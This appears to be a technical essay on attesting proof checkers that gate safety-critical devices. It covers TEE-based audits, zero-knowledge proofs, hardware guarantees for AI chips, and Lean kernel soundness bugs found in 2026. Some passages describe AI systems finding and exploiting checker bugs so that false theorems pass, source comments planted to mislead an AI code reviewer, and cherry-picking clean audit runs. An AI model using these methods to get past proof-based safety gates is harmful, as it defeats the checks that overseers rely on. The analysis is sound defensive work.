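Verifiers still need an allowlist, but it contains Kettle's own releases instead of everything that Kettle builds. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its settings, the disk image and Kettle itself, so it changes with each new release. A policy might accept version 0.4 or later on a certain processor platform with recent enough firmware. The inspectorate can rebuild each release and confirm its measurement before listing it. It can also import a signed list from a third party, but then it has to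 trust that party.

This list should be short, but a mistake in it affects more machines. If a Kettle release records hashes wrongly, removing it from the list fails every controller whose checker came from that release. A malicious build script might cause such errors, because Kettle, unlike Hugenroth and colleagues' system, doesn't yet run the project's scripts in a separate sandbox. The virtual machine protects Kettle from the host but not from the build inside it. Arko and Asad list a sandbox as a future goal. They also stress that Kettle doesn't evaluate the source code, so it would build any backdoor the source contained.

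### Auditing inside a TEE

Imamura's Attestable Audit is designed to supply the second kind of evidence. The rival company gives its source code to an attestable builder and an attestable auditor, each running in a TEE. The auditor runs the checks in its configuration. Each program then issues a certificate, an attestation report covering the following fields. The numbers are toy values for checker 83.

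| Field | Build certificate | Audit certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the source code | 26 | 26 |
| Hash of the build configuration | 14 | 14 |
| Measurement of the binary | 83 | |
| Hash of the auxiliary input | | 39 |
| Audit configuration | | Shown in full |
| Verdict | | Proof accepted |

The auxiliary input is private material that the audit needs, in this case a formal proof that the source code accepts only valid proofs. A proof checker inside the auditor checks this formal proof. The audit configuration is public because a verdict means little to someone who doesn't know what the auditor tested. Here it includes the exact statement the company had to prove.

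An attestation report has room for only a short value chosen by the program, so the builder hashes its three fields and puts the result there. With the toy hash, 26 and 14 give 2614, which leaves a remainder of 92. Then 92 and 83 give 9283, which leaves 68. The company sends the inspectorate the signed report and the three fields. If the company changed the 83 to 70, the inspectorate would compute 55 instead of 68 and reject the certificate.

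The inspectorate's verifier works through the evidence as follows.

1. It obtains an ordinary quote and log from the controller, which show that the controller has loaded a checker with measurement 83.
2. It checks that a genuine TEE signed the build certificate and that the fields hash to 68. It also checks that the builder's measurement is the one it has computed from the builder's published source or binary.
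3. It checks the audit certificate and the auditor in the same way.
4. It compares the two certificates and finds source hash 26 and build configuration hash 14 in both.
5. It compares the binary's measurement in the build certificate with the one from the controller, and both are 83.

Without seeing the source code, the binary or the proof, the inspectorate can now conclude that the running checker comes from source code for which the auditor accepted a proof of the stated theorem.

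Suppose the company wants to install a dishonest checker, 88, which accepts any proof that contains a secret password. Its source has hash 31, and the company can't get a good audit certificate for it because the required statement is false. The company can try to reuse the honest audit certificate, which contains source hash 26 and build configuration hash 14.

| The controller runs | Build certificate (source, configuration, binary) | Why the verifier rejects it |
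|---|---|---|
| Checker 88 | 26, 14, 83 | The controller reports 88, but the certificate is for 83 |
| Checker 88 | 31, 14, 88 | The build used source 31, but the audit examined source 26 |
| Checker 91, built from the honest source with a setting that skips steps | 26, 17, 91 | The build used configuration 17, but the audit covered configuration 14 |

The check on the build configuration would also catch an honest mistake like the one that produced checker 70.

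Only the builder and the auditor need TEEs. The controller can be an ordinary machine with a TPM and IMA, since the verifier only compares hashes. The company can use one pair of certificates for all 200 controllers. But the certificates cover only the checker, so the verifier still needs allowlist entries for the bootloader and the kernel.

The design hides the code but not which version is running, because every controller still reports 83. A hash also hides its input only if nobody can guess it. If the build configuration has ten on/off options, the inspectorate can hash all 1,024 possibilities and find the one that matches.

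Imamura has built only part of this system. Inside an SGX enclave, the prototype checks a Python script's syntax and runs Bandit, an existing tool that scans Python code for security problems. It then hashes a record containing the verdicts and the script's hash, and puts the result into an SGX quote. The prototype produces genuine audit certificates, though with fewer fields than the full design. It has no builder and doesn't carry out the verifier's comparisons. Imamura reports no timings and no trials with a proof checker, a fuzzer or an AI reviewer.

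### What a clean verdict establishes

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. A clean verdict means it detected no failure during the stated campaign. If one generated proof in a million triggers the division by zero in checker 58, a campaign of one million proofs has a 37% chance of missing the bug, and a campaign of ten million has about a 0.005% chance. Accepting a false theorem doesn't crash the checker, so the fuzzer also needs a way to detect wrong answers, such as submitting only proofs of statements known to be false.

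An AI code reviewer reads the source code and reports what it finds. The audit configuration includes the instructions given to the model, and a clean verdict means that this model, with these instructions, raised no objection. The reviewer might notice that checker 58 never tests for zero, even if a fuzzer missed it. But a clean verdict doesn't quantify the chance that a flaw remains, and the source code could contain comments meant to mislead the model.

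A proof checker can give the strongest verdict because the theorem it checks can cover every possible input. The company behind checker 58 could not obtain a certificate this way, since no valid proof exists that its source code accepts only valid proofs. But the theorem is about the source code, so the compiler must preserve the property. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because its proofs are about the machine code. Imamura notes that the auditor could receive such a proof as its private auxiliary input and check it.

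The auditor's proof checker must be sound. If the auditor used checker 58, a company could certify a dishonest checker with a proof that divides by zero.

Imamura leaves the relying party to set a policy for how much to trust each verdict. Someone therefore still has to write the statement, choose the tools, and decide which result is good enough for a valve. The attested auditor takes over only part of the certifier's job. Its audit certificate shows that a known program examined this source code, whereas a human certifier's signature shows only that the certifier signed.

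### Showing only the good results

A company can run many audits and present only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that relying parties set the audit configuration in advance, so the company can't choose an easy test.

An attested audit doesn't prevent the company from repeating a test whose outcome varies. Suppose an AI reviewer detects a flaw in 90% of its runs, and each run is independent. A company that runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean verdict. A fuzzer that generates new random inputs each time has the same weakness. The inspectorate could require the auditor to enter every run in a public log before it starts, so that failed runs would be visible. Repeating a proof check gains the company nothing, because the same proof always gives the same result.

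Another problem is that old certificates stay true. A certificate that a fuzzer found no failure in checker 58 is still true after somebody discovers the division by zero. The inspectorate can reject 58 by its hash, or it can add a proof that triggers this bug to the required tests. The second option excludes every checker with the same flaw, but all the companies then have to repeat their audits.

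### Tools, libraries and revoked hardware

The compiler in the builder and the tools in the auditor are part of the trusted computing base, so a corrupted compiler would still lead to valid certificates. Imamura requires both programs to be open to inspection, either as source code with a reproducible build or as published binaries. Wilde and colleagues found a low rate of reproducibility, so the makers of builders and auditors would have to plan for reproducible builds from the start. Publishing only the binaries is easier and still lets the inspectorate compute the measurements, but someone then has to study machine code to find a backdoor.

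Libraries can change after the audit. If checker 83 loads one from the controller's disk, the verifier still has to look up that library's hash in an allowlist, which causes the usual false alarms. The company could avoid this by building the library into the checker's binary. Each library patch would then require a new build and audit, but the inspectorate wouldn't have to list another hash.

The certificates contain no nonce, because the controller's own quote shows what is running now. They remain valid only while the inspectorate can trust the TEE that signed them. When a processor's maker fixes a serious flaw in the TEE's firmware, it revokes the old security version, and certificates from that version no longer pass verification. The company then has to run the build and the audit again on updated hardware. If the build isn't reproducible, the new binary may have measurement 84, and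 all 200 controllers then need a new checker even though the source code hasn't changed. With a reproducible build, the binary stays the same and the company only has to replace the certificates, although repeating a week-long fuzzing campaign takes another week.

Physical attacks are a further risk. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract a TEE's signing keys, which lets the attacker forge certificates. Imamura therefore recommends that a party with no motive to cheat, such as a cloud provider, host the builder and the auditor. The inspectorate would then depend on an institution again, but only to guard the machines.

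### The same claim as a zero-knowledge proof

*Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) describes the general idea behind these certificates. The prover and the verifier agree on a program that takes a public input x and a private input w and tests whether they fit together. If they fit, the TEE signs a report showing that the prover had some w that fits x. In the audit, x contains the source hash, the audit configuration and the verdict, while w contains the source code and the company's formal proof. A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same claim through cryptography, without special hardware.

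The TEE requires much less computation from the prover than a zero-knowledge proof does. According to Russinovich and colleagues, recent TEEs add less than 10% overhead to a computation, while producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. Verification can be quick with either method. An SGX report is about 2,355 bytes, and a laptop verifies it in 27 milliseconds. The simplest zero-knowledge proofs are 64 bytes and take less than a millisecond to verify, while those from one scheme for large computations are about 9 kilobytes and take about 100 milliseconds.

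Researchers have tried zero-knowledge versions of both the build and the audit. They used a zkVM, a simulated computer that produces a proof that it ran a program correctly. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) runs a small C compiler in a zkVM. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing checker for Lean proofs in a zkVM, so that someone can show that a theorem has a proof without revealing the proof.

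| Task | Ordinary running time | Time to produce the zero-knowledge proof | Time to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling a small, randomly generated C program (median of 200) | 0.009 seconds | 79 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Checking a Lean proof that n + m = m + n | 0.003 seconds | 957 seconds | 0.28 seconds |

Verifying the compilation proof takes far longer than repeating the compilation. In Ron and Monperrus's system the verifier has the source code, so it could recompile programs this small. The proof could be worthwhile for a build that outsiders find hard to reproduce. But it covers only the translation from C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, and not the later steps that produce the binary whose hash the controller reports.

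Extrapolating from the Lean figure would overstate the time needed for long proofs, because about 14 of the 16 minutes go to a final step that hides the proof, and the size of that step doesn't depend on the theorem. Even so, Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for a full software build, a fuzzing campaign or an AI code review.

A TEE can also be expensive if it lacks suitable hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite its name, ran safety benchmarks on a language model inside an Amazon enclave and bound the hashes of the model and the benchmark to the score. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, which the enclave could not use. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the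 enclave. Its accuracy on one benchmark was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% uncompressed, so a certificate for the compressed model is only rough evidence about the original.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove directly that a secret system meets a public specification, instead of proving that an auditor ran. Within two hours, the prototype could handle systems with about 4,000 states, or about two million if simple linear rules describe the system. This might be enough for the logic that opens and closes the valve, but a proof checker has far too many states. The proof is also about a model of the system, so somebody would still have to show that the software matches the model.

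Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the processor's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. If a hardware fault occurs during the computation, such as a stray particle flipping a bit, a TEE may sign a false result, whereas a zero-knowledge proof will fail verification. But a TEE can combine secrets from several parties. The inspectorate could submit secret test proofs and the company could submit its source code, without either seeing the other's. With a zero-knowledge proof, the party that produces the proof has to see all the private inputs.

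Neither method protects against a mistake in the program that does the testing. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the algorithm. According to Wang and colleagues, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the code behind that proof to produce a valid proof of an even faster algorithm that it did not have. A bug in the auditor's proof checker would be just as dangerous in a zkVM as in a TEE.

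A zero-knowledge proof also can't show what the controller has loaded. It could replace the company's build and audit certificates, but the inspectorate would still need a measurement signed by the controller's TPM to compare with 83.

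## How should a device attest a proof checker that changes often?

Whoever vouches for a proof checker, the inspectorate has to match that assurance with a measurement from the controller, and the measurement changes with every release. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports in *The State of Lean* that Lean had 12 releases in 2025. A controller that ran Lean and kept it current would have given the inspectorate 12 new hashes to approve that year, not counting operating system updates.

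### Proposals for devices that check proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want dangerous machines, including DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI, to have secure hardware that checks a proof of compliance with a formal specification before the machine acts. They call this a provable contract. An AI may write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People would have to understand only the specification and the checker. The checker can be short, and their example, for the Metamath proof language, is 300 lines of Python.

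For updates, Tegmark and Omohundro propose meta-contracts, which control how other contracts can change, for example by a precisely defined vote. They don't give a procedure for replacing the proof checker itself, or for showing a remote party which checker a device runs. To save time, they also suggest that the device's operating system record which proofs it has checked and not check them again, which would complicate an update. If checker 58 had accepted a proof that divides by zero, the device would still accept that proof after installing checker 59, unless the update also erased the record.

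In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors published the guaranteed safe AI framework. It requires a mathematical model of the world the AI system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The framework covers what to prove, but a device that enforced it would also need rules for replacing the program that checks the proofs.

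Dalrymple also had the original idea for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would build the checking into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the chip and a small guarantee processor, which checks how the owner uses the chip and can block that use. In the original version, the rules would have limited what later updates could do, which requires a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can ever update. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible at first, partly because the firmware would have to be perfect from the start. A permanent proof checker would have the same problem. It would be easy to attest because its hash would never change, but nobody could repair it.

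The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), has the most detailed update procedure of these proposals. In its procedure, the guarantee processor hashes the new firmware, checks the signatures on that hash against a list of authorised signers, and installs the firmware once k of the n signers have approved it. For example, the signers might be five governments, any three of which could approve an update. Some kinds of update can require more signatures than others, and an update can change the list of signers.

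If the device only reports how its owner uses the chip, Petrie and Aarne let the owner decide when to update, because the attestation identifies the set of guarantees in force. If the device enforces the rules, it stops working unless it regularly receives a licence, and each licence states a minimum firmware version. A three-month licence therefore lets an owner ignore an update for up to three months. The procedure specifies who must approve an update but gives the signers no test to apply to a new checker. They sign a hash of the whole firmware, so a change to any part of it requires a new round of signatures.

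### The parts of a proof system

A proof system has several parts, and a fault in some of them is much more dangerous than in others.

| Part | What it does | What a fault in it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Turns what people or AI systems write into a complete formal proof | Nothing worse than a rejected proof, if a separate kernel checks the result |
| Library | Supplies definitions and theorems for reuse | A wrong definition can change what the specification means |
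| Proof format | Carries the finished proof from the front end to the kernel | Mostly rejected proofs, unless the kernel misreads the file |
| Kernel | Tests every step | Let a false theorem through |
| Runtime | Manages the kernel's memory and arithmetic | Let a false theorem through |
| Axioms | The starting assumptions | Make a false theorem provable |
| Specification | States what has to be proved | Make a true theorem irrelevant to the plant |

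Lean's kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, according to de Moura. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) notes that the kernel will reject an invalid proof from faulty automation elsewhere in the system. Most changes to Lean are to those other parts. The release notes for version 4.34.0 list only eight of its 159 changes under kernel soundness and hardening (Lean, 2026).

This protection works only if the device gets its answer from the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's logic. A controller that relied on those check marks would have opened its valve despite the protection.

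### Four kernel repairs in eight weeks

A kernel is sound if it never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. People usually demonstrate a soundness bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can do this can also prove that any valve setting is safe.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel to make it faster and introduced some soundness bugs. Many more were discovered in the summer of 2026.

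| Release | What the kernel did wrong | Would nanoda, a separate checker, have rejected the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Accepted some definitions containing undefined variables | Not needed, since the attack works only from inside the kernel's own process |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Left some parameters of nested data types unchecked | Yes, unless the proof also exploited a bug in nanoda |
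| 4.33.0, 10 August | Failed to recognise some expressions that stand for the type of all statements | Yes |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Gave answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | Yes |
| 4.34.0 | Allowed data to be extracted from a proof | No |
| 4.34.0 | Mishandled memory when a 32-bit counter overflowed | Yes |

The flaw that nanoda shared made the kernel skip its rule against extracting data from proofs in one unusual case, where it did not recognise a proof as a proof. Lean needs this rule because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one proof of "there is a whole number" could contain the number 0 and another could contain 1. If the kernel allowed anyone to extract the numbers from these equal proofs, it would follow that 0 = 1.

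The counter overflow was in the runtime, and exploiting it required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which few plant controllers have. But the same release cannot be built with old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions can make Lean unsound in rare cases. The kernel's measurement therefore has to cover the libraries it uses as well as its own 8,000 lines of code.

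The July bug became public before anyone had repaired it. According to the extract skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. An entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), appears to describe the same bug. It came out on 20 August, so an inspectorate that watched only the catalogue would have kept approving the faulty kernel for 23 days after the fix.

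A flexHEG owner who received a three-month licence on 21 July could have put off all four releases until October.

AI systems helped to find most of these bugs. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the one that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three September flaws after using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for the equality flaw. An AI can try to get a false theorem accepted by attacking the checker, and in 2026 AI systems were already good at finding ways to do so. Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier argument that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem" therefore holds only for proofs that follow the rules.

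Lean's record doesn't show that it is worse than its rivals. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The 2026 bugs required deliberately constructed inputs, so they matter little to a mathematician checking her own work but a great deal to a controller that accepts proofs from an untrusted AI.

### Checking a proof with several kernels

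Lean can export a finished proof to a file that other kernels can read. These kernels include nanoda, written in Rust, and Lean4Lean, written in Lean. The Comparator tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and can run both Lean's own kernel and nanoda on the result. De Moura argues that if several kernels all accept a proof, one bug is very unlikely to affect them all.

That is a good argument about accidental errors. If two kernels each had an independent 1% chance of accepting a certain bad proof, the chance of both accepting it would be 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can look for a separate bug in each kernel and exploit both in the same proof, as Kumar did. According to Machine Logic, the false Collatz proof passed both Lean and nanoda. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda did not have Lean's bug but had an unrelated one, which its developers had only just fixed.

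How the device combines the checkers' answers also matters. Suppose the controller runs Lean's kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean, and follows the majority. Lean's developers believe that only Lean4Lean lacked the flaw that let a proof extract data from another proof. If they are right, such a proof would have passed by two votes to one, whereas requiring all three to agree would have kept the valve shut. Unanimity would also have stopped the counter overflow, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime. A majority vote might have failed there too, because Lean4Lean is a Lean program and does use the runtime.

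Petrie and Aarne suggest a different kind of vote, in which three guarantee processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and compare their outputs. This can expose a faulty or sabotaged chip but not an unsound kernel, because all three processors would run that kernel and produce the same wrong answer.

When every kernel must accept a proof, a single kernel can stop the plant if it runs out of memory or has a bug that makes it reject valid proofs. Updates can also cause such rejections. For example, since version 4.34.0, Lean's kernel refuses by default to compute whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes, so a valid proof that needs one would pass before the update and fail after it.

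### The property, stated precisely

Let K be a proof checker, L the rules of its logic, and A the list of permitted axioms. Then K is sound if:

for every statement s and every proof p, if K accepts p as a proof of s, then s follows from A by the rules of L

For Lean, L is a form of type theory, and A usually contains three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from each type in any collection of non-empty types, and the third concerns grouping equivalent objects. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a typical recent formalisation, relies on only these three axioms.

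All the bugs in the table were places where K did not implement L correctly, not faults in L itself. *Lean4Lean* cites a proof by Carneiro that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, with some additional assumptions about very large sets, is consistent. One can therefore try to prove that K is sound with respect to L, and two projects have tried.

*Lean4Lean* is a second kernel for Lean and an attempt to prove that kernel correct. The proof was partly finished in 2024. The code is useful as an independent check, but the inspectorate can't yet cite a complete proof that it is correct.

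*Candle* (2025) is a clone of HOL Light, an established proof assistant for higher-order logic, which is a different logic from Lean's. It has a complete theorem, which establishes that every fact exported by the machine code that actually runs is valid in higher-order logic. Candle's developers have also extended its kernel for speed, as Lean's did, but they proved the new part correct before relying on it.

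One advantage of Candle for a valve is that its hash would rarely change. CakeML, the project Candle belongs to, lists it among its less active projects. This inactivity could be a problem if the plant needed Candle on a new kind of processor. The engineers would also have to write their specification in higher-order logic, and they could not use proofs from Lean's library without translating them. Somebody would still have to trust the system that checked the proof about Candle and the processor description that the proof assumes.

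### A new checker approved by the old one

If each new version of the checker came with a proof of its soundness, the device could use its current checker to approve the new version without a list of hashes. This would be a natural use of Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts.

The old checker can, in principle, verify a proof that the new one has the property above, because the property only relates what a program accepts to what follows from the axioms. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of consistency from within a consistent logic of this strength, but the property does not involve consistency or truth.

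The practical difficulties are greater. If the old checker is unsound, an attacker can use the flaw to "prove" that a malicious replacement is sound, so a bug in one version can corrupt all the later ones. It would be safer for the inspectorate to have a different checker examine the proof.

The proof also has to be about the binary that the device will run. Chapin's *FUNPAC* studied firmware updates that carry formal evidence for the recipient to check. It found that tools could not yet adequately connect a binary to the source code in which its developers had expressed the conditions to verify, and that the logic systems lacked complete definitions of what processor instructions do. *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification*, by Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, proposes a more modest approach, which adds a manifest certifying the new firmware's behaviour to an existing IETF update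 format. The manifest is close to a property certificate, and the recipient has to trust it in much the same way.

### Axioms and specifications need attesting too

Even a sound checker can open the valve at the wrong time if someone has added a false axiom or left the second inlet out of the specification. Writing the specification is even harder for AI chips. Petrie and colleagues expect that developers can't yet define many of the relevant safety properties precisely enough for a device to check.

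A proof's author can also change what the statement means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes a plus sign between whole numbers mean multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0", which now means 1 × 0 = 0 and is therefore true. The example used no kernel bug, and it passed the official checks available at the time, including the one that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

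Suppose a tank at the plant is at 8 bar, opening the valve adds 1 bar, and the limit is 8 bar. The statement 8 + 1 ≤ 8 is false. With Rute's redefinition, it means 8 × 1 ≤ 8, which is true, so a sound kernel will accept a proof of it.

Comparator deals with this by having the person who sets the problem write the statement separately. It then checks that the submitted proof contains exactly the same declarations and uses only permitted axioms. The controller could do the same with a specification approved by the inspectorate. Its attestation would then have to cover the kernel, the list of axioms, the specification with every definition it depends on, and the code that turns a request such as "open the valve to 40%" into a statement to prove.

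Hashing definitions brings back some false alarms. In version 4.34.0, Lean's developers rewrote the definitions of "and", "or" and "not" for true/false values so that the kernel could process them faster. The new definitions give the same results, but a specification that uses "and" would have a different hash after the update, even if the engineers hadn't touched it. In August, Lean's developers had also replaced the definition of its floating-point numbers. The engineers can avoid most of these false alarms by giving the specification its own copies of the few definitions it needs, and hashing those instead of the library's.

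### A year of updates

Suppose that a year brings 12 releases of the front end, 12 of the operating system and one of the kernel, and that the inspectorate's plants use three hardware platforms. If the inspectorate approves whole disk images, every release produces a new image for each platform:

(12 + 12 + 1) × 3 = 75 new hashes

If it approves only the kernel, and isolates the kernel from everything else, it needs:

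1 × 3 = 3 new hashes

The first figure also depends on every plant installing the releases in the same order, because different orders would multiply the number of possible images. If reviewing one hash takes two working days, the inspectorate needs 150 working days a year to review the images and 6 to review the kernels.

One kernel release a year is an optimistic assumption for Lean, which had four releases with kernel repairs between 22 July and 14 September 2026. With four kernel releases in the year, hashing only the kernel would require 12 approvals instead of 84. That is still a seventh of the work, but each of the 12 would be urgent.

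Lean's own kernel comes in the same release as the front end and normally runs in the same process, so the binary that contains it changes every month even if nobody has edited the kernel's source code. Lean's February and June releases didn't include a kernel repair, but they contained 309 and 305 changes. To get down to three hashes, someone would have to build the kernel as a separate program with its own release schedule, or the plant could use a stand-alone kernel such as nanoda.

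### What the isolation has to do

Approving only the kernel is safe if no bad command can reach the valve even when the rest of the controller is completely hostile. The design must meet several requirements to ensure this.

1. No other program may change the kernel's memory. The bug of 22 July required a malicious program in the same process, and Lean's developers pointed out that such a program already had blunter ways to get a bad proof accepted. The front end should therefore run elsewhere and send only an exported proof.
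2. The isolated part must include the runtime and the arithmetic library, so that the measurement covers them.
3. The isolated part must construct the statement itself. If the front end could supply it, an intruder could send a valid proof that a 10% opening is safe and then ask for 40%.
4. Only the isolated part may hold the key for commanding the valve. Otherwise, the operating system could open the valve without asking. Each signed command also needs a nonce, so that an intruder can't replay an old one.
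5. The isolated part needs readings that the operating system can't alter, if the safety of a setting depends on the current pressure.

A TEE can meet the first two demands, and careful programming can meet the next two. The last one may require a direct connection to the pressure sensor, or a sensor that signs its readings.

The layer that provides the isolation also has to be measured, because some piece of software or hardware must always be identified by a hash or a key. If that layer is a small hypervisor with two releases a year, it adds 2 × 3 = 6 hashes, for a total of 9, which is still far fewer than 75. But if the kernel's isolation depended on a full Linux system with monthly updates, the total would be 39, more than half of 75.

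Isolation also doesn't guarantee that the plant keeps running, because an intruder who controls the operating system can withhold proofs and keep the valve shut. That is acceptable for a valve that lets pressure in, but a relief valve has to open in an emergency. Keeping it shut could cause the accident that the proof checker was meant to prevent, so it should have a mechanical release that needs no proof.

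### Five designs compared

The table applies the assumed year to five designs. The last one uses three independently written kernels, each isolated, with one release a year.

| Design | New entries for the inspectorate | Whom it has to trust | After a soundness bug | If an update is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole image | 75 | Its own reviewers | It removes every image that contains the faulty kernel | The update fails attestation unless a reviewer approves it |
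| Hash of an isolated kernel | 3, plus the isolation layer | Its own reviewers and the makers of the isolation layer | It removes 3 hashes | A bad front end can only stop the valve; a bad kernel fails unless a reviewer approves it |
| Signer and minimum version | None, but it raises the minimum after a security fix | The developers, and whoever guards their key | It raises the minimum once a repaired version exists | The update passes at once |
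| Property certificate | None; the certifier issues the certificates | The certifier | The certifier revokes the certificate | The update passes only if the certifier misses the fault |
| Agreement of three isolated kernels | 9, plus the isolation layer | At least one of the three teams | The others may still reject the bad proof | One bad kernel can keep the valve shut but can't open it |

Under a signer rule, controllers could have installed 4.32.2 on 28 July 2026 and passed attestation immediately. An inspectorate with a hash list would first have had to approve the new version, but it could also have examined the repair, which is much less work for a separate kernel than for an image with hundreds of unrelated changes.

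None of the first four designs would have helped between 25 and 28 July, when a working exploit was public and no repaired version existed. An inspectorate that knew about the exploit could only have stopped the plants or accepted the risk. Requiring three kernels to agree might have helped, depending on whether nanoda was up to date and whether Lean4Lean had the flaw. Agreement is therefore worth the six extra hashes if the proofs come from an untrusted AI, which can try thousands of attacks. If the plant's own engineers write the proofs, a single kernel is probably enough, because they are very unlikely to prove False by accident.

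A property certificate would suit the isolated kernel, since a certifier, or an attested audit, could examine its 8,000 lines far more thoroughly than a whole system. But the certifier would have to be available at short notice. One that took a week to examine each repair would have spent four of the eight weeks from July to September on Lean's repairs.

Petrie and Aarne's k-of-n signatures improve on a single signer. If three of five parties must approve each kernel, a thief needs three keys instead of one, but an urgent repair also needs three signatures. Their scheme allows different thresholds for different updates, so the parties could require three signatures to add a kernel and only one to withdraw it. A faulty kernel would then lose approval as soon as one party was convinced of the bug, but any one of the five could also shut down every plant.
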